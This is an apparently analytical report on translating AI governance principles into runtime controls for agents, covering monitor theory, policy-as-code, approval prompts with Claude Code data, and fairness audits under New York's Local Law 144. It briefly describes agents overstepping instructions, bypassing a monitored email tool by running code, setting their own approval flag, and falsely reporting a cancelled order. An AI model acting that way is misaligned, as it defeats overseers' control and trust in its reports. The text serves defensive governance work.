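The third row is the most difficult. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) points out that two systems can both be described as fair while using different measures, demographic parity and equalised odds. For suppliers, demographic parity would require the agent to shortlist small and large firms at the same rate. Equalised odds would require it to shortlist capable firms at the same rate whatever their size, and likewise for incapable ones. To check equalised odds, the company would need to know how well firms it never hired would have done the job.

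"Contestable" differs because it concerns what happens after the ranking. A supplier has to learn about the result, object to it and get a considered answer. A check that runs before the agent saves its ranking can't provide any of this.

Koch therefore assigns the requirement to the design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. A company could add a definite runtime rule, such as barring the agent from using a supplier's postcode, but the ranking could still be unfair for other reasons even if software enforced that rule perfectly. Koch says a test of his method should measure, among other things, "policy fidelity", meaning whether a control preserves the meaning of the original objective.

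His rubric has no weights and no passing score, so two teams could rate the same requirement differently. It is most useful for finding why a rule won't work at runtime.

### What a monitor can't guarantee

Some rules are precise but still impossible to enforce while an agent runs. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when it is about to break the policy. Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

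Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. If a run breaks a safety property, there is a point at which it has broken it for good, whatever happens afterwards. In symbols, let Γ be the set of acceptable runs, σ a run, σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps and τ any continuation. Γ is a safety property if

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ.

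The rule that the agent must not place an order above €5,000 without approval is a safety property, because once the agent has placed such an order, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The monitor can check a proposed order against the approvals so far and block it before it is placed if it lacks approval.

The monitor can't enforce a rule that every supplier who contests a ranking must eventually get an answer. However long a supplier has waited, the agent could still answer tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation. It also can't make the agent write the answer. Schneider gives the example of a customer who has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before it delivers, but the seller can still stop without delivering.

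Adding a 30-day deadline makes it clear when the agent has broken the rule, but a monitor can't enforce the deadline by stopping the agent, because the days keep passing. It could enforce a limit of 1,000 program steps that way, since a halted program takes no more steps. With a deadline in days, the monitor can only warn somebody while there is still time to act. The company therefore needs an employee who will answer the supplier if the agent doesn't.

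A monitor also can't fully enforce a rule against leaking information, for a different reason. Whether an email gives away a secret depends partly on whether the agent would have written the same email if the secret had been different, and a monitor can't determine this from one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a confidential file", but this also blocks harmless messages. At the extreme, a monitor that blocks everything enforces every safety property. A company that reports no violations should therefore also report how much useful work its agent completed.

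Basin and co-authors (2012) describe later models in which a more powerful monitor can suppress a program's actions and insert its own. This allows it to enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, the monitor could send a supplier a standard acknowledgement, but it still couldn't give the considered answer that makes a ranking contestable.

Even for a safety property, the monitor must observe every relevant step and be able to stop the agent, and the agent must not be able to tamper with it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule about sending must cover them all. This is much harder when an agent can write and run code, because it may be able to send an email without using the email tool.

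### When two permitted steps add up to a violation

The procurement agent has to open confidential quotes to compare prices, and it has to email suppliers to ask for better offers. If it mentions one supplier's price in an email to another, it discloses confidential information through two permitted steps. Instead of removing the agent's access to quotes or email, a sequence rule could hold emails to other suppliers for review once the agent has opened a confidential quote. The monitor needs little memory to enforce this. Schneider's version, which forbids sending a message after reading a file, has two states, "no file read" and "file read".

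Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, develop this idea into a general framework, which they call "policies on paths". A policy *j* is a function

π*ⱼ*(*A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ*) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent's identity, *Pᵢ* the steps it has taken, *s\** the step it proposes and *Σ* what the organisation knows about all its agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that looks only at the agent and the type of action. An instruction in the agent's prompt isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes a bad step less likely without stopping one that the agent proposes anyway.

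*Σ* matters when different agents take the two steps. In the paper's example, a bank must maintain an information barrier between its advisers and traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help with a task. Each agent stays within its own permissions, and only a shared record of who has seen what reveals that information may have crossed the barrier.

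Some of the paper's policies give a graded score. One takes the highest sensitivity rating among the data the agent has touched and divides it by the top of the scale. After opening a quote rated 4 out of 5, the agent would get a score of 0.8 for any email to an outsider, even one that only asks about delivery dates. Because the score depends on what the agent has read rather than what it wrote, a harmless email scores the same as one that leaks the quote, as Schneider's analysis predicts.

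The system then combines the scores of all policies:

*v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π*ⱼ*).

Three policies that each give a step a score of 0.2 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. If the company blocks steps that score above 0.4, the agent can't take this one, even though no single policy would have blocked it. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts one risk twice when two policies react to the same confidential quote.

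Their approval policy shows how easily a sequence rule can go wrong. An external action by a high-risk agent violates the policy if no human approval appears earlier in the run. Read literally, this means that a manager's approval of a €6,000 order for chairs also authorizes a €60,000 order for servers later in the same run. The rule needs to tie each approval to a particular vendor and amount.

The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. At least two of the three authors have ties to Kyvvu, the company whose product is the paper's reference implementation. In that product, the scores serve as a measure of severity because nobody has yet collected enough data to calibrate them as probabilities.

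Software for sequence rules exists. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes temporal logic as the dominant language for specifying what agents may do. In this notation, **G**(*tool_call* ⇒ **X** *verify_output*) means that the step after every tool call must verify the tool's output. A monitor can block any other next step, but it can't make the agent perform the verification.

Such rules depend on an accurate history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the defences supplied with agents mostly check individual calls or prompts, and argues that rules about history require trustworthy records of where data came from. If the company's records label the confidential quote as public, the rule about emails will never apply to it.

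### Three ways to write the rule

Before a monitor can check a rule, somebody has to put the rule into a form the monitor can use. The form affects which mistakes are likely.

| | Policy code | Policy card | Policy as prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes in | Written rules and descriptions of the agent's tools | Obligations that compliance staff have collected and interpreted | Design documents, source code and risk controls |
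| Produces | Rules that an engine evaluates in the same way every time | A structured file with rules, evidence and links to frameworks | Instructions and examples for a language model that judges messages |
| Typical misreading | A field in the code stands for less than the word in the policy | A case falls between the rules, or a link to a law is wrong | The model overlooks rules or judges a message out of context |

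#### Policy code

Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is one language for policy code. In Cedar, the €5,000 rule could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"CreatePurchaseOrder",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.amountEur > 5000 &&
  !context.approvedByManager
};
```

The rule relies on other software. Cedar can only allow or refuse a request, so another program has to turn a refusal into a question for a manager. That program must also set *approvedByManager* from the real approval record, because an agent that could set this field could approve its own orders.

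AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial service that checks each of an agent's tool requests against Cedar rules, outside the agent's own code. Standard Cedar evaluates each request without reference to earlier ones, according to InfoQ's (2026) report on Dogwood, a newer language that adds conditions about earlier actions. According to AWS's documentation, Dogwood checks a rule against the history of one "policy session", so a company using it has to decide where a session ends. If a new session starts every morning, a rule against emailing a competitor after reading a quote won't stop an agent that reads the quote on Monday and sends the email on Tuesday.

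People can write such code by hand, or a language model can translate ordinary prose into it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that uses language models for this translation. One model drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the written policy. A conventional program checks for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and a second model checks whether the rules match the text.

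Mondl and colleagues tried the approach on a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 rules for the same policy by hand. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks with the agent's default tools, the new rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The agent may have skipped a required step, such as asking for confirmation, in all of them. But a single rule banning all writing would also have blocked them. The test measured how much of the policy the code covered, not whether the agent could still do its job.

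A translation can omit a requirement or invent one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checks for invented rules by having a translator who sees only the code restate it in plain language, then comparing the result with the original requirement. This check is sensible, but it can fail if both translations rest on the same misunderstanding, such as reading "purchase" as "purchase order". *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) acknowledges that a model may also produce different code from the same text on different occasions. A company should therefore review one version and keep it instead of regenerating the rules each time.

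As long as the code doesn't change, it gives the same answer to the same request. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system for agents, cautions that this consistency doesn't make the answer correct or the policy complete.

#### Policy cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that contains an agent's rules, the evidence the agent must record, the permitted exceptions, the review dates and links to the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Each rule names a subject, an action, a resource and a condition, and it allows, denies or escalates the action. This structure is close to Koch's tuple. Compliance staff can maintain the file without changing the agent's code.

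The paper's example is a payments agent for a British bank. The published rules allow a low-risk payment of up to 2,000 to a known payee. They escalate a payment if the risk score is high, or if it is for 1,000 or more to a new payee. They deny a payment if, for instance, the customer has failed an identity check. None of these rules covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a known payee or one of 500 to a new payee. The paper prints only some of the rules, so the full set may cover both cases. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on what the enforcing software does when no rule applies.

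Mavračić provides a validator, but the checks he describes wouldn't find such a gap. They test whether dates are in order, required fields exist and the card contains at least one link to each framework. They don't test whether a link is right, so a card can pass even if it cites an article that has little to do with the rule. The card's effect also depends on what reads it. A gateway between the agent and the payment system can block a payment, whereas an agent that interprets its own card may misread it.

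#### Policy as prompt

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) leave the rules in ordinary language. A model reads a project's design documents and extracts sentences that restrict what may go into or come out of the agent. A second model checks them. The system then turns the rules, with examples, into prompts. Security engineers review these prompts before a third model uses them to judge each message as the agent runs.

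This approach suits rules that can't be expressed as fields and numbers, such as "answer only questions about human resources". But it left out many rules in the 2025 test, where the best model found 53% of those that engineers had identified for a human resources application and 19% for a security application. Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. Still, a company can't tell from the finished prompt which rules are missing, so it has to compare the prompt with the original documents.

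The judging model can also miss context. One of the paper's examples allows the message "Update my address on Workday", while another blocks a message containing a street address because the address is personal data. An employee could therefore ask to change their address but not give the new one, unless the model considered both messages together.

The three forms can be used together. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) suggests fixed rules for explicit prohibitions and a language model for ambiguous cases. For the procurement agent, code is the better choice for the €5,000 limit. A model could help decide whether an email reveals a competitor's price, provided the company accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong.

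### Which version was running

Suppose an auditor finds that the procurement agent placed a €7,000 order without approval in March. The company gives the auditor a policy file that contains the €5,000 rule. The file shows that somebody wrote the rule, but not that it was in force when the agent placed the order.

To establish that, the auditor needs to know several things about that moment:

- **The policy:** which version was active, and whether it could block anything. AWS, for example, offers a log-only mode that records what a rule would have decided but doesn't act on it.
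- **The tools:** whether the agent had a second way to buy things that the rule didn't cover.
- **The model and the prompt:** which versions produced the order, and which model judged it if the guardrail was itself a prompt.
- **The data behind the rule:** what the approval record contained at the time. For the vendor rule, this would be that day's list of approved vendors.

Software engineers call this kind of record-keeping configuration management. It involves identifying the parts of a system, controlling changes to them, recording their status and checking that the running system matches the record. Quessadda-Vial (2026) applies it to agents in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*. She separates the approved configuration from any particular run, because an agent can create new components as it works. She compared five platforms for operating AI applications and found that all keep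 versions of prompts, but none has a built-in way to set a baseline for the whole configuration. A company using such a platform might be able to retrieve the prompt it used in March, but not the combination of prompt, model, tools and policy that was running then.

A company can link a run to its configuration with a hash, a short code computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file changes. Kaptein and colleagues propose computing a hash when the company registers an agent and checking the running version against it at the start of each task. If the two don't match, the task doesn't start. Their system also logs the policy version at every step. But a hash covers only what is in the file, so it stays the same if the file names a model hosted by a supplier and the supplier updates that model without changing its name. The company would need the supplier to provide fixed, dated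 versions.

These records are more useful when the rule is code, because an auditor can rerun the check with the stored inputs and the right policy version and should get the same decision. A check made by a language model may give a different result the second time, so the company also has to keep the original result. Cuneo and colleagues add that the record should distinguish what an agent attempted from what took effect, and the agent's own account of an action from the authoritative record. For example, an agent might report that it cancelled the €7,000 order when the vendor's system shows that the order went through.

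Detailed logs also create a risk, because they can contain the confidential quotes and personal data that the rules are meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing the decisions and version numbers separately from the content of each step, and restricting access to the content more tightly. The auditor could then confirm that the €5,000 rule was active in March without reading any supplier's prices.

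## What is lost and stretched: human oversight and fairness traced step by step

A log can show that the €5,000 rule was active in March and that a manager approved a particular order, but not whether the manager read the order before clicking "approve". Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can understand and question what a high-risk system does, so a log may not capture everything the article requires.

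### Human oversight from principle to prompt

The table follows human oversight through five texts. It ends with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on how people respond to its approval prompts. A coding agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but the provider of a high-risk agent could choose the same kind of prompt.

| Text | Key words | What the step drops | What the step adds |
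|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | "capacity for human agency and oversight" | (start of the chain) | (start of the chain) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | "Agency", and all systems that are not high-risk | A legal duty and five abilities for the overseer |
| AI RMF, an outcome under Map | "defined, assessed, and documented" | "Effectively", and the five abilities | A written process |
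| SP 800-53, control AC-3(2) | "dual authorization" | Understanding, interpreting and stopping | A second person, and a list of actions |
| Claude Code's original default | "every file write and bash command asks for approval" | The second person | A prompt before each of these actions |

A company puts these texts in this order when it uses crosswalks to turn a legal duty into something it can build, though nobody derived the texts from one another.

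Besides the five abilities, Article 14 gives the purpose of oversight, which is "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights" (quoted from DATUREX's copy of the legal text, *Art. 14 AI Act*). But the article gives its powers to the overseer and none to a job applicant, although other parts of the Act give applicants some rights.

On automation bias, the European Commission's text says overseers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement is weaker than it first appears, because overseers can be aware of the tendency and still rely too much on the output.

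Much of the remaining meaning disappears in the AI RMF. An organisation can achieve the outcome by writing a procedure, assessing it and filing the result. The assessment could test whether overseers notice mistakes, but the outcome does not require this.

AC-3(2) is specific again, but it has a different purpose. NIST's discussion presents two-person approval as a defence against insider threats, such as a dishonest employee. It offers less protection against discrimination, since two managers can both approve an unlawful rejection. The control also requires two people, so a company can't meet it by counting the agent's request as the first authorisation and the user's click as the second.

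The prompt lets one person refuse a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as "purposefully conservative", and in one respect it is, because the agent has to wait so often. But the person who sees the command may have no idea what it does. Of the five abilities in Article 14, the prompt directly provides only part of the fourth, the power to disregard or override what the system proposes.

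### What people do with approval prompts

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines, for example among pilots, long before language models existed. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, that it occurs in both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. If they are right, warning overseers about automation bias will meet the requirement that they be "aware" of it without reducing it much, and a second approver will help less than a company might hope.

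Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic studied this in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share rises to over 40% after about 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. In the August figures, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

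Anthropic's answer was auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. To compare the classifier with users, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

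The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. They also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, perhaps because of boredom, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the second person in AC-3(2) might help. If two people each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, together they would catch about 25%. The true figure could well be lower, because each may assume that the other has checked properly.

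### What the Claude Code figures can't show

An approval rate is a poor measure of how well people review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A careful user who refuses exactly those ten approves 99% of requests. A careless user who refuses 30 harmless requests and lets all ten dangerous ones through approves 97%, and so looks stricter. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't prove that users became less careful, since the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

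The experiment avoids this problem because every tester saw a command that was known to be dangerous. But the testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer whose customer database was at risk might check more carefully. However, people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. The figure also comes from software commands, and a recruiter reviewing a ranking of applicants may do better or worse.

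Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Both percentages exclude unflagged sessions, so they don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. Anthropic published all of these figures to justify a change to its own product.

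The classifier has limits too. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In these misses, it often detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

That advice looks odd given a 13.6% detection rate, unless people review a few important decisions better than a stream of small ones. Some evidence supports this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more harm, because they may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

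A provider that relies on approval prompts to meet Article 14 would therefore need its own evidence, beyond a log of approvals, that its overseers catch errors. It could plant faulty recommendations among real ones and count how many the overseers catch.

### Fairness from anti-discrimination law to a ratio

US anti-discrimination law can prohibit a hiring practice that excludes a much larger share of one group than of another, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The employer may be able to defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, so a court has to weigh the statistics against the employer's reasons.

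Federal guidelines added a simple test, the four-fifths rule, for deciding which cases deserve attention. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's, agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The rule doesn't define discrimination. As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, has called it "merely a rule of thumb".

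New York City's Local Law 144 turned the arithmetic behind this rule into a duty to publish. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. An independent auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

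impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

Gerchick and colleagues give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants, for selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the tool advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78 and would fail the rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

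Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But employers don't hire everyone above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, so the published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the interview rates are 0.16 and 0.04, a ratio of 0.25.

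Turning the law into the ratio drops the employer's justification, any remedy for a rejected applicant, and discrimination based on age, disability or pregnancy, but it adds a number that anyone can compare. The city's rules also don't settle how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

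### What employers published

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

The study doesn't show that about 95% of them broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. Of 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has a tool that falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this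 "null compliance". They also sampled only employers that tend to hire graduates, and the students couldn't see notices sent only to people who had applied.

Under this definition, an employer can take a tool outside the law by saying that recruiters treat its score as one factor among several. If those recruiters accept nearly every recommendation, as Claude Code's users do, the recommendations determine the outcome in practice, but the tool needs no audit. Nominal human oversight would then remove a protection against unfairness.

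Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private, since a low ratio could help someone sue them. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues' data are consistent with employers hiding unfavourable audits, but don't prove that they did.

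Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because one low ratio among many puts a whole audit in that group. Other findings were stranger:

- Some audits used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, which measures a random number generator and not the tool.
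- In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.
- In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown.

Missing data can change the result. Suppose 40 of 100 women advance, the men's rate is 0.5, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, if none of them advanced, and 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5, if all of them did. The women's impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the audits that disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that these applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

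Official scrutiny came late, in December 2025, when the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same 32 published audits in which DCWP had identified one. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists AI-related practices among the department's priorities, so enforcement may look quite different in a year or two.

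### Five kinds of change

Both traces contain the same kinds of change, although they don't always occur at the same point.

| Change | Human oversight | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome becomes a process | Effective oversight becomes a documented procedure | Fair hiring becomes a yearly audit |
| A duty to affected people becomes a duty of internal management | Protecting applicants' rights becomes following company policy | A rejected applicant's claim becomes the employer's paperwork |
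| A judgement becomes a threshold | "Appropriate" oversight becomes approval above €5,000 | Weighing an employer's reasons becomes a ratio of 0.8 |
| A broad harm becomes a security property | Risks to fundamental rights become insider threats or destructive commands | Discrimination becomes tampering with a hiring model |
| A proxy replaces the thing measured | Clicks stand for attention | Scores above the median stand for chances of a job |

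Requiring a process instead of an outcome is often the mildest of these changes. Nobody can guarantee that an overseer will catch every error, so it makes sense to require training and tests. The change does damage when people can follow the process perfectly without affecting the outcome, as when an employer publishes a ratio of 0.3 every year.

Affected people can lose the power to complain when a duty owed to them becomes a matter of internal management. Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue under it. The employer must produce a document for the city or face a fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The same shift occurs when a company reads Article 9 as a duty to manage risks to itself.

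Thresholds can appear even where lawmakers avoided them. Local Law 144 sets none, but one audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that rated results green, yellow or red, and every result was green. Another auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

The shift to security is harder to notice because the control may work well. Anthropic designed its classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If a recruiter told a coding agent to write a program that ranks applicants by postcode, the agent's commands might fit none of these categories, and the classifier could allow them all while working as designed.

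### Whether a measure captures what it should

Social scientists are familiar with the problem of replacing something with a proxy. *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach, applies social science methods to algorithms. It calls fairness a construct, something people cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe, using assumptions. *Construct validity* is the extent to which the resulting measure captures what it is supposed to capture.

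Jacobs and Wallach divide this into several questions, and a measure can do well on one and badly on another. Content validity is whether a measure covers the whole construct. The impact ratio covers sex and race but not disability or age, so at best it captures part of fairness in hiring. An approval log covers the power to refuse but not whether the person understood the request.

Convergent validity is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. A log from the Claude Code experiment would have shown that a person reviewed every prompt, but the planted commands showed that most people missed the danger. When two measures of oversight disagree this much, at least one is measuring something else, and here it's fairly clear that it's the log, which records clicks.

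A good measure should also not pick up unrelated things, a property called discriminant validity. If an employer advertises more widely and many of the women who respond lack a licence the job requires, the women's impact ratio falls even though the tool treats each applicant as before.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. If employers withhold bad ratios, the published ones will look better every year even if hiring doesn't change. Gerchick and colleagues mention a related risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most flattering result.

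Jacobs and Wallach treat reliability, or whether repeated measurements give similar results, separately. The impact ratio is a simple division, but its result can vary between auditors because the city's rules let them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Suppose such a group has a selection rate of 0.6, while men have 0.5 and women 0.4. The women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, if the auditor counts the small group as the most selected, and 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, if the auditor leaves it out. Two honest auditors with the same data could therefore disagree on whether the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. Differences over which groups to compare also explain most of the ratios above 1.

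### The case for narrow rules

Someone who has to enforce a rule could reply that the losses are worth it because people can test a narrow control. A prompt has a definite moment at which a person approves or refuses, which is what allowed Anthropic to measure how often users catch a dangerous command. No comparable experiment exists for "human agency and oversight". The poor result also led Anthropic to replace the prompts as the default for many users within months. A vague duty of oversight could have stayed in a policy document for years while everyone assumed it worked.

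People can also enforce a narrow control. Because the rules state what an audit summary must contain, the Comptroller's staff could say that the city had probably missed at least 16 problems. If the law had only told employers to use fair tools, every employer could have claimed to do so, and the city would have had to fight each case from the beginning. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that runs the law's tests, but also reports problems with data reliability and with how the law treats demographic groups. Despite its faults, Local Law 144 made figures public that applicants and researchers would otherwise never have seen.

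Specification can also expose disagreement, which Mittelstadt argued a word like "fairness" hides. During the city's rule-making, employers, auditors and civil society groups argued over which tools the law should cover and who counts as independent. These were disagreements about fairness, and it was better to have them before the rules took effect than afterwards in each company's compliance department.

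Auto mode raises a similar disagreement about the purpose of oversight. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check prevented far more harm than people did. If the purpose is to reduce risk, as Article 14(2) suggests, a company should use the automated check. But if oversight is also meant to keep people in charge of decisions that affect others, the check can't replace them, however well it performs. Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so a provider of a high-risk system can add such a check but can't rely on it alone. The OECD's phrase covers both purposes, and nobody had to choose between them until an automated check proved better than people at reducing risk.

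This reply succeeds as an argument against leaving principles unspecified, but it doesn't show that a particular specification is good. Gerchick and colleagues could find so many faults in the audits because the rules were definite, but many of those faults were in audits that followed the rules.

### When narrowing is legitimate

Narrowing a duty is easiest to defend when the wider duty stays in force. The four-fifths rule works reasonably well as a reason to investigate. A low ratio leads someone to look at the employer's reasons, and applicants can still bring a case when the ratio is high. The rule becomes harmful when an employer presents a ratio of 0.81 as proof that its tool doesn't discriminate.

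Whoever narrows the duty should also say what they left out and who is dealing with it. A company could reasonably state that its approval prompts cover only the power to refuse, that training covers interpretation, and that a separate mechanism stops the agent. An auditor could then check each part. If the company maps the prompt to Article 14 as a whole, the auditor can't see which abilities the prompt leaves out.

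A company also needs to check each proxy regularly against what it stands for. This means planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them before approving, and comparing a scoring tool's published ratio with who got interviews and jobs. Some proxies will fail these checks, and the company then has to change the control, even if its auditor and customers were satisfied with it.

The choice should not belong only to those who benefit from a narrow reading. An employer that decides whether the law covers its own tool can save money by choosing the easier answer, as can a provider that sets its own acceptable level of risk. A bad choice harms applicants, so they or their representatives should be able to see the choice and object to it before it becomes a control.

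## Who writes the mappings

A job applicant who wanted to object to a narrow reading of Article 14 would first have to find out who chose that reading. It could have been a government agency, a committee made up mostly of company employees, a software vendor or a language model.

### NIST's public list

NIST keeps a public list of crosswalks for the AI RMF. Outsiders supplied nine of its 12 entries.

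| Provider | What it mapped to the AI RMF | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | A draft of ISO/IEC 23894 (since replaced); the OECD principles, the proposed EU AI Act and two US government texts; Singapore's AI Verify | January and October 2023 |
| INCITS, a US standards body | ISO/IEC 5338 and 5339; ISO/IEC 23894; ISO/IEC 42005 | April 2024 and August 2025 |
| IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator | AI Verify, this time for generative AI | May 2025 |
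| TTA, a Korean telecoms standards body | Korea's guidebook for trustworthy AI | December 2024 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Japan's AI guidelines for business, in two documents | April and September 2024 |
| University of California, Berkeley | Its own taxonomy of trustworthiness | December 2023 |
| Microsoft | ISO/IEC 42001 | Undated |
| BSA, a trade group of software companies | Its own framework for building trust in AI | April 2023 |

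IMDA, TTA, Berkeley and BSA each mapped a text they had produced or helped to produce. They know these texts better than anyone else, but they also gain if the texts appear to fit a well-known American framework.

To be listed, a crosswalk must map the AI RMF to a resource that is free to use online, reflect the AI RMF accurately, and not advertise anything. NIST staff review each submission against these conditions, none of which requires the crosswalk to reflect the *other* text accurately. This may explain how Microsoft's crosswalk was listed with wrong ISO clause numbers. NIST disclaims both endorsement and comprehensive coverage, which is sensible given such a limited review.

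NIST evidently doesn't apply the first condition strictly, because five of the 12 entries concern standards that ISO sells. Anyone who wants to check Microsoft's mapping has to buy ISO/IEC 42001, which costs around 200 Swiss francs.

The only entry on the AI Act dates from January 2023 and covers the Commission's proposal, which lawmakers later changed a great deal. A company that wants a crosswalk from the AI RMF to the law in force has to get it elsewhere, often from a vendor.

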